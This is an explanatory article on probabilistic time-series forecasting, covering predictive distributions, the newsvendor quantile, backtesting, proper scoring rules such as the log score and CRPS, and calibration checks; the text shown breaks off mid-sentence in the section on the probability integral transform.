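# Probabilistic Forecasting of Time Series with Distributional Regression and Bayesian Model Averaging

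## Why forecasters give a distribution instead of one number

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as hourly temperatures, monthly sales or quarterly inflation. A point forecast gives a single number for a future value of the series. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over future quantities or events. Distributional regression is one way to build this predictive distribution. It lets the spread and shape of the outcome's distribution depend on predictors, whereas ordinary regression relates only the mean to them. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) mixes the distributions of several models and gives more weight to those that the data support.

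Demand for probabilistic forecasts comes from people who have to act before the outcome is known. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) mentions health authorities planning hospital capacity, power grid operators balancing supply and demand, and financial risk managers, whose work depends more on the tails of the distribution than on its centre.

### Ways to write down a predictive distribution

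The running example uses two invented models that forecast next quarter's inflation, in percent. Model A gives a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and Model B gives one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Inflation then comes out at 2.8.

The bell curve is a probability density, so the area under it between two values is the probability that inflation falls between them. Its height is not a probability and can exceed 1 if the distribution is narrow enough. Model B's curve is twice as wide as Model A's, so it is half as tall.

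The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the probability that the outcome is at or below a given value. At 3 percent inflation, Model A's CDF is 0.977 and Model B's is 0.5. A central bank worried about inflation above 3 percent would therefore see a risk of about 2 percent under Model A and 50 percent under Model B.

A quantile is the value at which the CDF reaches a given probability. The 10% quantile of Model A is 1.36, so under that model inflation has a one in ten chance of being at or below 1.36 percent. For counts and other discrete outcomes, there may be no value at which the CDF exactly equals the given probability. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses a general definition that covers this case: an α-quantile is any value x for which the probability of an outcome below x is at most α and the probability of an outcome at or below x is at least α.

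Two quantiles make a prediction interval. The 10% and 90% quantiles enclose the central 80% of the distribution.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Density at the outcome, 2.8 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Probability of inflation above 3 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 10% quantile | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 90% quantile | 2.64 | 4.28 |
| 80% prediction interval | 1.36 to 2.64 | 1.72 to 4.28 |
| 95% prediction interval | 1.02 to 2.98 | 1.04 to 4.96 |

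The outcome of 2.8 lies outside Model A's 80% interval but inside its 95% interval. This one miss is weak evidence against the model, because a correct 80% interval misses one time in five. Both are prediction intervals, which give a range for a value that has yet to occur. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warns against confusing them with confidence intervals, which give a range for a fixed but unknown parameter, such as the long-run mean of inflation.

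An ensemble represents the distribution by a set of forecasts of the same quantity, called members. Weather services produce them by running one model many times from slightly different starting conditions. A statistician can draw a thousand random values from Model A, or add the model's past errors to a point forecast. The share of members above 3 percent estimates the probability of inflation above 3 percent. An ensemble is convenient when no formula for the distribution exists, but a small one gives only coarse probabilities. With 20 members, each represents 5 percent of the probability, so a 1 percent quantile can't be estimated without a further assumption about the tails.

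The density and the CDF each specify the whole distribution. An interval or a short list of quantiles gives part of it, which may be all a user needs.

### Why the best order is a quantile

Operations researchers study the decision problem of a newspaper seller, who must choose how many copies to buy before knowing the day's demand. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, write the cost of an order a when demand turns out to be D as

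cost = o × (copies left over) + u × (copies short),

where o is the overage cost, the loss on each unsold copy, and u is the underage cost, the profit lost on each customer who leaves without one.

Suppose the seller buys a paper for 1 euro, sells it for 4 euros and cannot return it. Then the loss on each unsold copy, o, is 1 euro, and the profit missed on each copy the seller is short, u, is 3 euros. Demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Should the seller buy 100 copies?

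Consider one extra copy on top of an order a. Write F for the CDF of demand. With probability 1 − F(a) a customer wants the extra copy and the seller gains 3 euros. With probability F(a) it goes unsold and the seller loses 1 euro. The extra copy pays for itself as long as 3 × (1 − F(a)) is greater than F(a), so the seller should keep adding copies until F(a) reaches 3/4. In general the best order satisfies

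F(a) = u / (u + o),

and it is the quantile of demand at that probability, which the literature calls the critical fractile. Here it is the 75% quantile, about 113 copies. An order of 100 costs the seller 31.9 euros a day on average in lost sales and unsold papers. An order of 113 costs 25.4 euros, a fifth less, and the seller has learned nothing new about the mean.

The best order depends on the spread of the forecast as well as the costs. If the standard deviation were 40 and the mean still 100, the best order would rise to 127. With the original spread, but a cost of 3 euros for an unsold copy and 1 euro for a missed sale, the best order would fall to about 87. The point forecast would be 100 in all of these cases.

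Costs this unequal are common outside newspaper selling. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) cites Kolker's empirical study of hospital staffing, in which the critical fractiles were about 0.76, 0.73 and 0.67, and uses 0.7 in its own tests on nursing and COVID-19 data. When the seller also knows the weekday or the weather, the best order is the critical quantile of demand conditional on those predictors, a standard result that *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) takes as its starting point. Distributional regression can estimate these conditional quantiles.

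The rule assumes that the seller knows the distribution of demand, but sales records are a poor guide to high demand, which is the part that matters here. On a day when the papers sell out, the record shows only how many were stocked, not how many customers wanted. Kumar and Mouchtaki calculated the worst-case excess cost for a standard method of correcting such data, given 50 past days. Ordering high on one of those days, to observe demand in full, cut that cost by about 23.5%, and doing so on five days cut it by about 61%.

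The best point forecast depends on how errors are penalized. Gneiting explains that it is the mean of the predictive distribution under squared error and the median under absolute error. If forecasters aren't told the penalty, a well-informed one can therefore score worse than an uninformed one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared a statistician, who knew the true process and always reported the mean, with a pessimist, who reported 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who reported the median scored 0.86.

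*Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats the full predictive distribution as the forecast, and any single number as a decision someone makes with a particular loss function in mind. A publisher of forecasts rarely knows every reader's loss function, so it makes sense to publish the distribution and let readers derive the number they need.

Not every user needs to see the full distribution. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, drew on five applied problems to distinguish several kinds of user. Those with little at stake do not need probabilities, and people who want to limit the risk of a bad outcome may do best with a single percentile. Raftery sees a role for full calculations with an explicit loss, but only in a limited range of applications. The newspaper seller falls in between and needs only one quantile, provided that somebody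 has worked out the distribution behind it.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2018), in *Exploring the sources of uncertainty*, separate uncertainty about the data, the parameters and the model.

The outcome is partly random even when the forecaster has the right model and parameters. If Model A were exactly true, inflation would still scatter around 2 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5. Distributional regression mainly addresses this source of uncertainty by describing the size of the scatter and how it changes with conditions.

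In practice, forecasters estimate a model's parameters, such as the 2 and the 0.5 in Model A, from limited data, so the true values remain uncertain. If the mean were estimated from 20 independent quarters, allowing for its error would raise the forecast's standard deviation only from 0.5 to about 0.51. Chatfield considers the effect usually minor, though it may matter with fewer than about 50 observations, many parameters and long lead times. Bayesian methods account for this uncertainty by averaging over plausible parameter values, which they can do in distributional regression as well as in BMA.

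The difference between Model A and Model B reflects uncertainty about which model to use. Their means are one percentage point apart, and neither model's stated spread allows for the possibility that the other is right. BMA mainly addresses this source of uncertainty.

Petropoulos and colleagues showed how uncertain the choice of model and its parameters can be. They took a monthly series of 126 observations, separated out the irregular part, and reshuffled blocks of it to create 99 alternative versions of the series. An automatic procedure then chose an exponential smoothing model (one that weights recent observations most heavily) for each version. It chose the same form as for the original data in only 27 of the 99. When they kept that form fixed and re-estimated its parameters, the main smoothing parameter ranged from 0.24 to 0.68.

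They then repeated the exercise on 4,004 series from two forecasting competitions. With exponential smoothing, the average percentage error was 13.90 for a single chosen model. Combining forecasts from different model forms reduced it to 13.65, combining over parameter values gave 13.76, and combining over reshuffled data alone gave 13.95. ARIMA, a second family of models, also improved most when the form varied. The differences are small, but they suggest that choosing one model and ignoring the alternatives makes forecasts less accurate. They concern point forecasts, so they do not measure how wide an interval should be.

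Chatfield cites an example from the statistician David Draper in which the forecast distributions were too narrow. Draper compared 10 econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The models disagreed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total predictive variance came from uncertainty about the future within the selected model, the only part that analysts normally report.

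Intervals that are too narrow are a general problem, and the oil price is one example. In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post carried by R-bloggers, the statistician Rob Hyndman recalled finding that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models covered only between 71% and 87% of the data held back from the fit. He attributed the gap to sources of uncertainty that the intervals leave out. In addition to the three above, he listed uncertainty about whether the process that generated the past data will continue.

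### What changes when the data have an order in time

A forecaster may use only the information available when making the forecast. Besher and colleagues write the target as the distribution of a future value given the history observed so far. The same restriction applies to predictors. A regression of inflation on the oil price in the same quarter may fit very well, but the forecaster must predict the oil price before using it, and the inflation forecast should include the uncertainty in that prediction.

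Forecast errors also tend to persist from one period to the next. *The Development and Deployment of a Model for Hospital-level COVID-19 Associated Patient* (2020), which forecasts demand on hospitals, assumes that if a forecast is too low in one period, the next is likely to be too low as well. This matters for any decision that covers several periods. Suppose the forecast error for each of four quarters has standard deviation 1. The error of the four-quarter total has standard deviation 2 if the errors are independent and 4 if they are perfectly correlated. The four separate predictive distributions are the same in both cases, so a planner who needs the total has to forecast the quarters jointly.

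Separate intervals can mislead even when errors are independent. If each month of a year has a 95% interval, there is a 46% chance that at least one month falls outside its interval.

Uncertainty usually grows with the horizon, the distance between the date of the forecast and the date it refers to, because new shocks arrive in every period on the way. How fast it grows depends on the model. Let the standard deviation one quarter ahead be 0.5:

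- In a random walk, where each value is the last one plus a shock, the variance is proportional to the horizon. Eight quarters ahead the standard deviation is 1.41.
- In simple exponential smoothing with smoothing parameter α, the variance h steps ahead is 1 + (h − 1)α² times the one-step variance. With α = 0.4, the standard deviation after eight quarters is 0.73.
- In a first-order autoregression, each value keeps a fixed fraction of the last one's distance from the mean. If the fraction is 0.8, the standard deviation after eight quarters is 0.82 and can never exceed 0.83.

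Chatfield criticises the habit of applying the random-walk rule to other models, where it can be seriously wrong. Intervals also don't always widen with the forecast horizon, since some seasonal methods give wider intervals near a seasonal peak than for later, quieter months.

Errors in a model's parameters matter more at long range. *Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic* (2019) notes that, for sea ice forecasts, their effect may be small 6 months ahead and very large 600 months ahead. When a straight trend line is fitted to 40 quarters of data, uncertainty about the line adds about 5% to the standard deviation of the forecast for the next quarter. It adds about 30% to the forecast for 40 quarters ahead, because the effect of a small error in the slope builds up over those ten years.

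Finally, conditions can change, gradually or suddenly. Chatfield gives the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war as examples. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), reports research by Clements and Hendry that found structural shifts and misspecified models to be the most persistent sources of error in macroeconomic forecasting. Neither distributional regression nor BMA removes this problem automatically. If every candidate model assumes that old relationships will hold, averaging the models will not help much when those relationships change.

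### The rolling backtest

Testing a model on the data it was fitted to will overstate how good the method is. Chatfield cites an experiment with neural networks on a well-known series of airline data, in which the one-step errors on new data had about twice the standard deviation of the errors on the fitting data. The ratio was larger for the more complicated networks.

A rolling backtest keeps the two apart while respecting the order of time. Chatfield credits an early version to Williams and Goodman in 1971. With 80 quarters of inflation, it could run as follows:

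1. Fit the model to quarters 1 to 60 only.
2. Issue a predictive distribution for quarter 61, and store it with the inflation that occurred.
3. Add quarter 61 to the data, refit, and forecast quarter 62.
4. Continue to the end of the series.

This yields 20 forecasts one quarter ahead and 17 forecasts four quarters ahead. The four-quarter forecasts cover overlapping periods, so they carry less information than 17 independent trials would. At each step, the analyst can keep all the earlier data for fitting, as here, or drop the oldest quarter. Dropping old data helps the model adapt when conditions drift but makes the parameter estimates noisier.

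Williams and Goodman applied the procedure to monthly counts of business telephone lines. They built their intervals directly from the percentiles of past errors because the errors resembled a skewed gamma distribution more than a normal one, and the results were promising.

A backtest is unreliable if the model uses information from after the forecast date. This happens when the backtest uses revised inflation and output figures, which statistical agencies release after the first published ones. It also happens when an analyst tries many models on all 80 quarters and then backtests the best one. A backtest that avoids both problems produces a list of predictive distributions, each paired with the outcome that followed, as with Models A and B and the inflation rate of 2.8.

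## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule assigns a number to a predictive distribution once the outcome is known. Analysts rank forecasters by their average score over the cases in a backtest. Scores are penalties here, so lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats them as rewards, which only reverses the sign.

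### What makes a score proper

Write S(P, y) for the penalty when the forecast is P and the outcome is y, and S(P, Q) for the average penalty when outcomes follow the distribution Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q.

A forecaster who believes Q then expects no other report to score better than Q. The rule is strictly proper if the two expected scores are equal only when P = Q, so that any other report scores worse on average. The absolute error of the forecast's median is proper but not strictly proper, because two distributions with the same median get the same score.

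Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that inflation will exceed 3%. The table gives the expected penalty for four reported probabilities under three rules. The linear penalty is 1 minus the probability reported for the outcome that occurred. The Brier score is the square of the linear penalty, and the log score is minus the natural logarithm of that same reported probability.

| Reported probability | Linear rule | Brier score | Log score |
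|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% does best under the linear rule by reporting 100%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for reporting p is 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², which is lowest when the forecaster reports 70%.

Gneiting and Raftery found the same fault in real weather forecasts. They took 16,015 five-member ensemble forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000. The ensemble was underdispersed, as the typical error of its mean was 1.55 times its spread. They centred a normal distribution on the ensemble mean, multiplied the ensemble's standard deviation by a factor r, and chose the r with the best average score. Four proper scores gave factors between 1.62 and 2.41, which widen the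 forecast. The linear score, which rewards the density at the outcome, gave 0.05. A score that rewards the probability within one millibar of the outcome, which meteorologists had used to assess ensembles, gave 0.02. An analyst relying on either of these two scores would have concluded that the forecasts had almost no uncertainty.

No one in this example was trying to cheat. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* argues more generally that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently, whether or not anyone wants to influence the forecaster.

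Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities only on average. Under the Brier score, the forecaster who says 100% beats the honest one in seven quarters out of ten but still has the worse mean score. Counting wins would therefore rank the wrong forecaster first. Analysts often average each model's rank when they compare models over many series. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) finds that average ranks, win rates and medians can all put the wrong model first, and recommends scaling each series and averaging the scores instead.

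### The log score

For a continuous outcome the log score is −log f(y), where f is the forecast density. To prove that it is strictly proper, suppose outcomes follow the density q and the forecaster reports p. The expected extra penalty for reporting p instead of q is

−E[log(p(y)/q(y))],

where y follows q. For any positive x, log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Therefore

E[log(p(y)/q(y))] ≤ E[p(y)/q(y)] − 1 ≤ 0,

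because the average of p/q under q is the integral of p over the values that q allows, which cannot exceed 1. The extra penalty is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q agree. Statisticians call it the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log score is

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

With inflation at 2.8, Model A scores 0.23 + 1.28 = 1.51 and Model B scores 0.92 + 0.02 = 0.94. Model A's first term is smaller because its forecast is sharper, but its second term is larger because the outcome is 1.6 of its standard deviations from its mean. The difference of 0.57 means that Model B's density at the outcome is 1.76 times Model A's.

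A single quarter is weak evidence about which model is better. If Model A were exactly true, its log score would average 0.73 and Model B's 1.54. If Model B were true, its log score would average 1.42 and Model A's 4.23. Wrongly using Model A, the narrow model, therefore worsens the average log score by 2.81, more than three times the 0.82 from wrongly using Model B, the wide one.

### Pinball loss for quantiles and intervals

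Some forecasters publish only quantiles. The pinball loss of a quantile forecast q at probability level α is

- α × (y − q) if the outcome is above q,
- (1 − α) × (q − y) if it is below.

At the 90% level, the pinball loss per unit of error is nine times as large when the outcome is above the forecast quantile as when it is below. The average loss is lowest at the true 90% quantile for the same reason that the newspaper seller orders up to the critical fractile. The seller's cost is (u + o) times the pinball loss at level u/(u + o), so with the prices used earlier it is four times the loss at the 75% level.

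Model A's 90% quantile of 2.64 was too low by 0.16, which gives a loss of 0.143. Model B's was too high by 1.48, which gives a loss of 0.148. These losses are almost equal, but the losses at the median are very different, at 0.40 for Model A and 0.10 for Model B.

The pinball losses at the two ends of a prediction interval combine into the interval score. For an interval that should miss the outcome with probability α, the score is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Model A's 80% interval has a width of 1.28 and a penalty of 1.59 for missing the outcome, for a total of 2.87. Model B's interval is twice as wide but contains the outcome, so its score is just its width, 2.56.

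Choosing the narrowest intervals among those with the right coverage can favor a method that misstates the uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery showed this with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a series whose volatility depends on its last value. One method used the true conditional quantiles. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 95.01% of the time and had an average width of 4.00. Another method, designed to minimize width, had 94.98% coverage and an average width of 3.79 because it shrank the interval to a single point when uncertainty was highest. The interval score, where lower is better, was 9.55 for the true quantiles and 10.64 for the other method.

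### The CRPS in three forms

The continuous ranked probability score judges the whole CDF. Its usual definition is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where the indicator 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below the threshold z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold the integrand is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome is at or below z. At 2.5 percent the correct answer was no. Model A had given "yes" a probability of 0.84, which costs 0.71, while Model B had given it 0.31, which costs 0.10. At 3 percent Model A does much better, with a penalty of 0.0005 against 0.25. The CRPS adds up these penalties over all thresholds.

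The second form is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels from 0 to 1. Using only the nine levels from 10% to 90% gives 0.60 for Model A and 0.27 for Model B, and finer grids approach the exact values. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) describes the interval score as the same idea sampled at two levels. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that a weighted average of interval scores converges to the CRPS as the number of intervals grows, which makes this average convenient for forecasts given as a list of quantiles.

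In the third form, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome. On its own it would be improper, since a forecaster could minimize it by reporting only the median. The second term subtracts half the average distance between two draws, which removes the incentive to hide uncertainty. In the inflation example, the first term is nearly the same for both models, 0.82 and 0.81, but the second is 0.28 for Model A and 0.56 for Model B.

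For a normal forecast with z = (y − μ)/σ, Gneiting and Raftery give the closed form

CRPS = σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where Φ and φ are the CDF and density of the standard normal distribution. Model A scores 0.54 and Model B 0.25. These numbers are in percentage points of inflation, like the data. For a point forecast the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, so point and probabilistic forecasts can share a table. A bare forecast of 3 percent would have scored 0.20 this quarter and beaten Model B. If Model B were true, however, the bare forecast would average 0.80 and Model B 0.56.

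An ensemble of m members calls for a correction. The obvious estimate of the second term averages |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all m² pairs, but m of these pair a member with itself and have distance zero. The estimated spread is then too small and the score too high. Five draws from the correct normal distribution with standard deviation 1 would average 0.68, although the distribution itself averages 0.56. With 50 draws the figure is 0.58. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the unbiased version:

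(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − 1/(2m(m − 1)) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The correction matters most when comparing ensembles of different sizes. The corrected score estimates the score of the distribution the members were drawn from. The uncorrected score measures the forecast of a user who has only the five members and gives each a 20% chance.

### The choice between the log score and the CRPS

Both scores are strictly proper, though the CRPS requires distributions with a finite mean. With enough data, either score ranks the true distribution first. In practice, forecasters compare models that are all somewhat wrong, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank such models differently even with unlimited data.

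The log score depends only on the forecast density at the outcome. In 1979, the statistician José Bernardo argued that a score should depend on nothing else, and showed that under regularity conditions the log score is essentially the only proper score with this property. Gneiting and Raftery consider his premise debatable. Atmospheric scientists have long wanted scores to reward probability placed close to the outcome, as the CRPS does.

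A third forecast, Model C, spreads its probability evenly between 2.9 and 3.1 percent. When inflation comes out at 2.8, Model C's log score is infinite because it had ruled out that outcome. Its CRPS is 0.17, better than Model B's 0.25. The milder penalty can be defended on the grounds that a planner who prepared for 3 percent lost very little. Over many forecasts, the CRPS does penalize Model C's false precision. If outcomes followed Model B's distribution, Model C's CRPS would average about 0.77, compared with 0.56 for Model B.

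**Unlimited penalties.** In the weather study, optimizing the log score gave the largest widening factor, 2.41, and optimizing the CRPS gave the smallest among the proper scores, 1.62. Gneiting and Raftery attribute the log score's large factor to a few occasions when the five members almost coincided and the forecast became far too narrow. They consider the CRPS an attractive alternative because such cases affect it less.

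Organizers have tried to limit the damage by capping the penalty. The FluSight Challenge, an influenza forecasting competition, used a log score where higher is better and set its minimum at −10. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that the capped score is no longer proper. A forecaster who gives an event less than about a 1 in 22,000 chance can report zero and move that probability elsewhere without any added penalty.

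An unlimited penalty is useful because differences between small probabilities can matter a lot. Suppose one forecaster gives a market crash a 1 in 100 chance and another gives it 1 in a million. If the crash happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, while their log scores are 4.6 and 13.8. The CRPS is a sum of Brier scores, so it is similarly lenient, as *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* also mentions. Users who care about rare disasters have good reason to look at the log score, provided that a few cases don't decide the ranking.

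When the true probability is 70%, the Brier score penalises forecasts of 50% and 90% equally on average, but the log score penalises 50% less. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, between two forecasts of a binary event that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, the log score always gives a better score to the less confident one. The CRPS is symmetric, so using Model A when Model B is true raises the average CRPS by 0.38, and so does the reverse mistake.

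Du (2021), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues for the log score because it can be interpreted directly in terms of probabilities and bits of information, and because smooth transformations of the variable do not affect its comparisons. If an economist switches from sales to the logarithm of sales, every forecaster's log score changes by the same amount. The CRPS may then rank the forecasters differently.

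Volatile periods dominate the average CRPS, because even a perfect normal forecast has an average CRPS proportional to its standard deviation. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that this can produce unintuitive rankings, and they propose a standardized version that remains proper. Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on the use. A retailer who pays for every unsold unit does lose more in volatile weeks. For extreme rainfall, however, *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) argues that accuracy may matter equally everywhere, since each area has built its infrastructure for its own conditions.

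Forecasters often divide by the score of a reference forecast instead, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting skill scores are generally improper. A constant fixed in advance avoids this problem.

The log score needs a density, which not every forecast provides. A rainfall forecast often has a positive probability of exactly zero rain, and an ensemble is only a list of values. The analyst must then choose how to construct a density, and the choice affects the score. The CRPS works with any CDF or sample, which also makes it practical for training neural weather models. Forecasters can also manipulate the log score through the density they submit. In a 2005 forecasting challenge, the outcomes took only certain discrete values, so entrants could improve their log scores by placing tall, narrow spikes of density on those values.

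*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) recommends matching the score to the decision, particularly in small samples, after showing that changing one parameter of the scoring rule reorders a set of synthetic models. Du recommends always including the log score. These recommendations are compatible. An organization that knows its costs, like the newspaper seller, can use the pinball loss at its own critical fractile. One that publishes for many users should report both the log score and the CRPS where a density exists, and choose the main one before seeing the results. If the two scores rank the models differently, it should examine the cases with the largest log scores.

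### Why judging only extreme events discredits good forecasters

Public attention usually turns to forecasts after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, though the scientists were later acquitted. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only when a disaster has occurred can rank a bad forecaster above the best possible one.

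The simulation has 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is normally distributed with mean μ and variance 2/3, and μ varies from case to case with variance 1/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and reports the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution and reports it every time. The extremist knows μ but adds 2.5 to it. The middle columns of the table use only the outcomes above 1.64, the highest 5%.

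| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | Log score, all cases | CRPS, top 5% only | Log score, top 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. When an outcome is 2, luck is usually part of the reason, so the perfect forecaster's mean on those occasions averages only 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. The extremist's advantage on extreme cases is largest when little is predictable. When μ accounts for most of the variation, the perfect forecaster is best on the extreme cases too.

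Selecting cases by their outcome makes any proper score improper. If only cases with outcomes above a threshold are scored, a forecaster does best by putting all the probability above the threshold, because false alarms are never scored. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that reviews its demand forecasts only for days when the strawberries sell out by noon. Even calibrated forecasts will look too low on those days. The shop can safely select cases by the forecast instead, for example by reviewing all the days for which it predicted high demand.

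Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. One quarter ahead, a model with changing coefficients and volatility had a better CRPS than a simple autoregression with constant volatility, 0.143 against 0.167. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, the simple model scored better, 0.214 against 0.236. Scores restricted to those quarters also made the simple model look better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which is hardly plausible.

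A threshold-weighted CRPS can emphasize extremes without this fault. It multiplies the integrand by a weight w(z):

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Setting w(z) to 1 above 3 percent inflation and 0 below limits the score to thresholds above 3 percent, but still scores every quarter. When inflation is 2.8 percent, Model B receives a penalty of 0.117 for its 50% chance of exceeding 3 percent, while Model A receives almost none. Model A would receive a large penalty in a quarter with inflation at 4 percent. The score remains proper because the weight applies to thresholds and no cases are excluded. In the simulation, this score again ranks the extremist last, and in the US data the more flexible inflation model leads again, with 0.018 against 0.026.

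Weighted scores, however, do not add information about rare events. If no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the forecast with the thinner tail above the threshold scores better, even if the true tail is heavy. In one of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, tests based on weighted scores increasingly favoured the wrong forecast as the threshold rose. Waghmare and Ziegel report more generally that for any distribution, there is another with a different kind of tail and an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the first.

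### Scoring a whole path

Scoring each quarter separately cannot reveal whether a forecast has the right correlation between quarters, which matters to a planner who needs their total. The energy score extends the CRPS to a vector of outcomes, such as four quarters of inflation, by replacing the distance between two numbers with the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors:

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

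Here X and X′ are independent paths from the forecast. The score is strictly proper when the expected distances are finite, and an ensemble of simulated paths is enough to estimate it. For a single quarter, the score equals the CRPS.

In theory, any error in the joint distribution worsens the expected energy score, but wrong correlations can worsen it very little. Suppose the errors for two quarters each have standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.8, but a forecaster treats them as independent. The forecast then gives the two-quarter total a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 1.90, which is about a quarter too low. This mistake raises the expected energy score by only 3%, from 0.843 to 0.868. It would raise the expected joint log score by 0.51, but that score requires a joint density, which many systems that simulate paths do not provide.

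Waghmare and Ziegel cite work by Pinson and Tastu on this weakness, and describe the variogram score that Scheuerer and Hamill proposed as a remedy. For each pair of periods, the variogram score compares the size of the actual difference between the two values with its expected size under the forecast. It is more sensitive to correlation but is not strictly proper, because adding the same constant to every value of a forecast leaves the differences unchanged, so the score cannot detect that bias. The two scores therefore work best together. In *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025) recommend using several scores for multivariate forecasts. They build proper scores for particular features by first transforming the path. For the planner, this could mean computing the CRPS of the total.

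### Testing a difference in mean score

A lower mean score may be luck. Diebold and Mariano proposed a test in 1995 that works with the difference between two forecasters' scores in each period, dₜ. If d̄ is the average of n such differences, the test statistic is

t = √n × d̄ / σ̂,

where σ̂² estimates the long-run variance of the differences. If the two forecasters have the same expected score, t approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A value beyond ±1.96 rejects equality at the 5% level.

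The estimate σ̂² has to allow for correlation over time, because one surprise can affect the errors of four consecutive forecasts made four quarters ahead. Even ideal forecasts k steps ahead can have errors that are correlated up to k − 1 periods apart. Lerch and colleagues therefore describe an estimator that adds these terms:

σ̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₖ₋₁),

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γⱼ is their covariance with the differences j periods earlier.

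The backtest of 80 quarters gave 17 forecasts four quarters ahead. Suppose the mean score difference is 0.10, the standard deviation of the differences is 0.20, and their correlations at one, two and three quarters are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Ignoring the correlations gives t = 2.06, which looks significant. Including them raises σ̂ from 0.20 to 0.37 and lowers t to 1.12, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. With only 17 forecasts, even the corrected t is a rough estimate.

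The choice of score affects how often the test finds a real difference. If one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, the test based on the log score is close to the most powerful test. It can lose this advantage when both forecasts are imperfect. When Lerch and colleagues compared two such forecasts on data drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, the CRPS test identified the better one more often than the log score test.

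Eight tests on the US data compared the flexible model with the simple autoregression for inflation and output growth, one and four quarters ahead. Seven had p-values between 0.00 and 0.06. The eighth, which used the log score for output growth four quarters ahead, had a p-value of 0.37, although the flexible model had the lower mean score there too.

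## How to check whether probabilities match outcomes

A mean score shows which forecaster did better, but not why. A forecaster may have a poor CRPS because its forecasts misstate the uncertainty, or because they state it correctly but contain little information about the future. Calibration checks test for the first problem by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the outcomes occurred.

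### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome, F(y). With inflation at 2.8, the PIT is 0.95 for Model A and 0.42 for Model B. Model A assigned 95% probability to values at or below 2.8, so inflation was unusually high relative to its forecast.

If the forecast is continuous and equals the true distribution, the PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It is at or below 0.1 exactly when the outcome is at or below the forecast's 10% quantile, which happens 10% of the time. The same holds at any level u:

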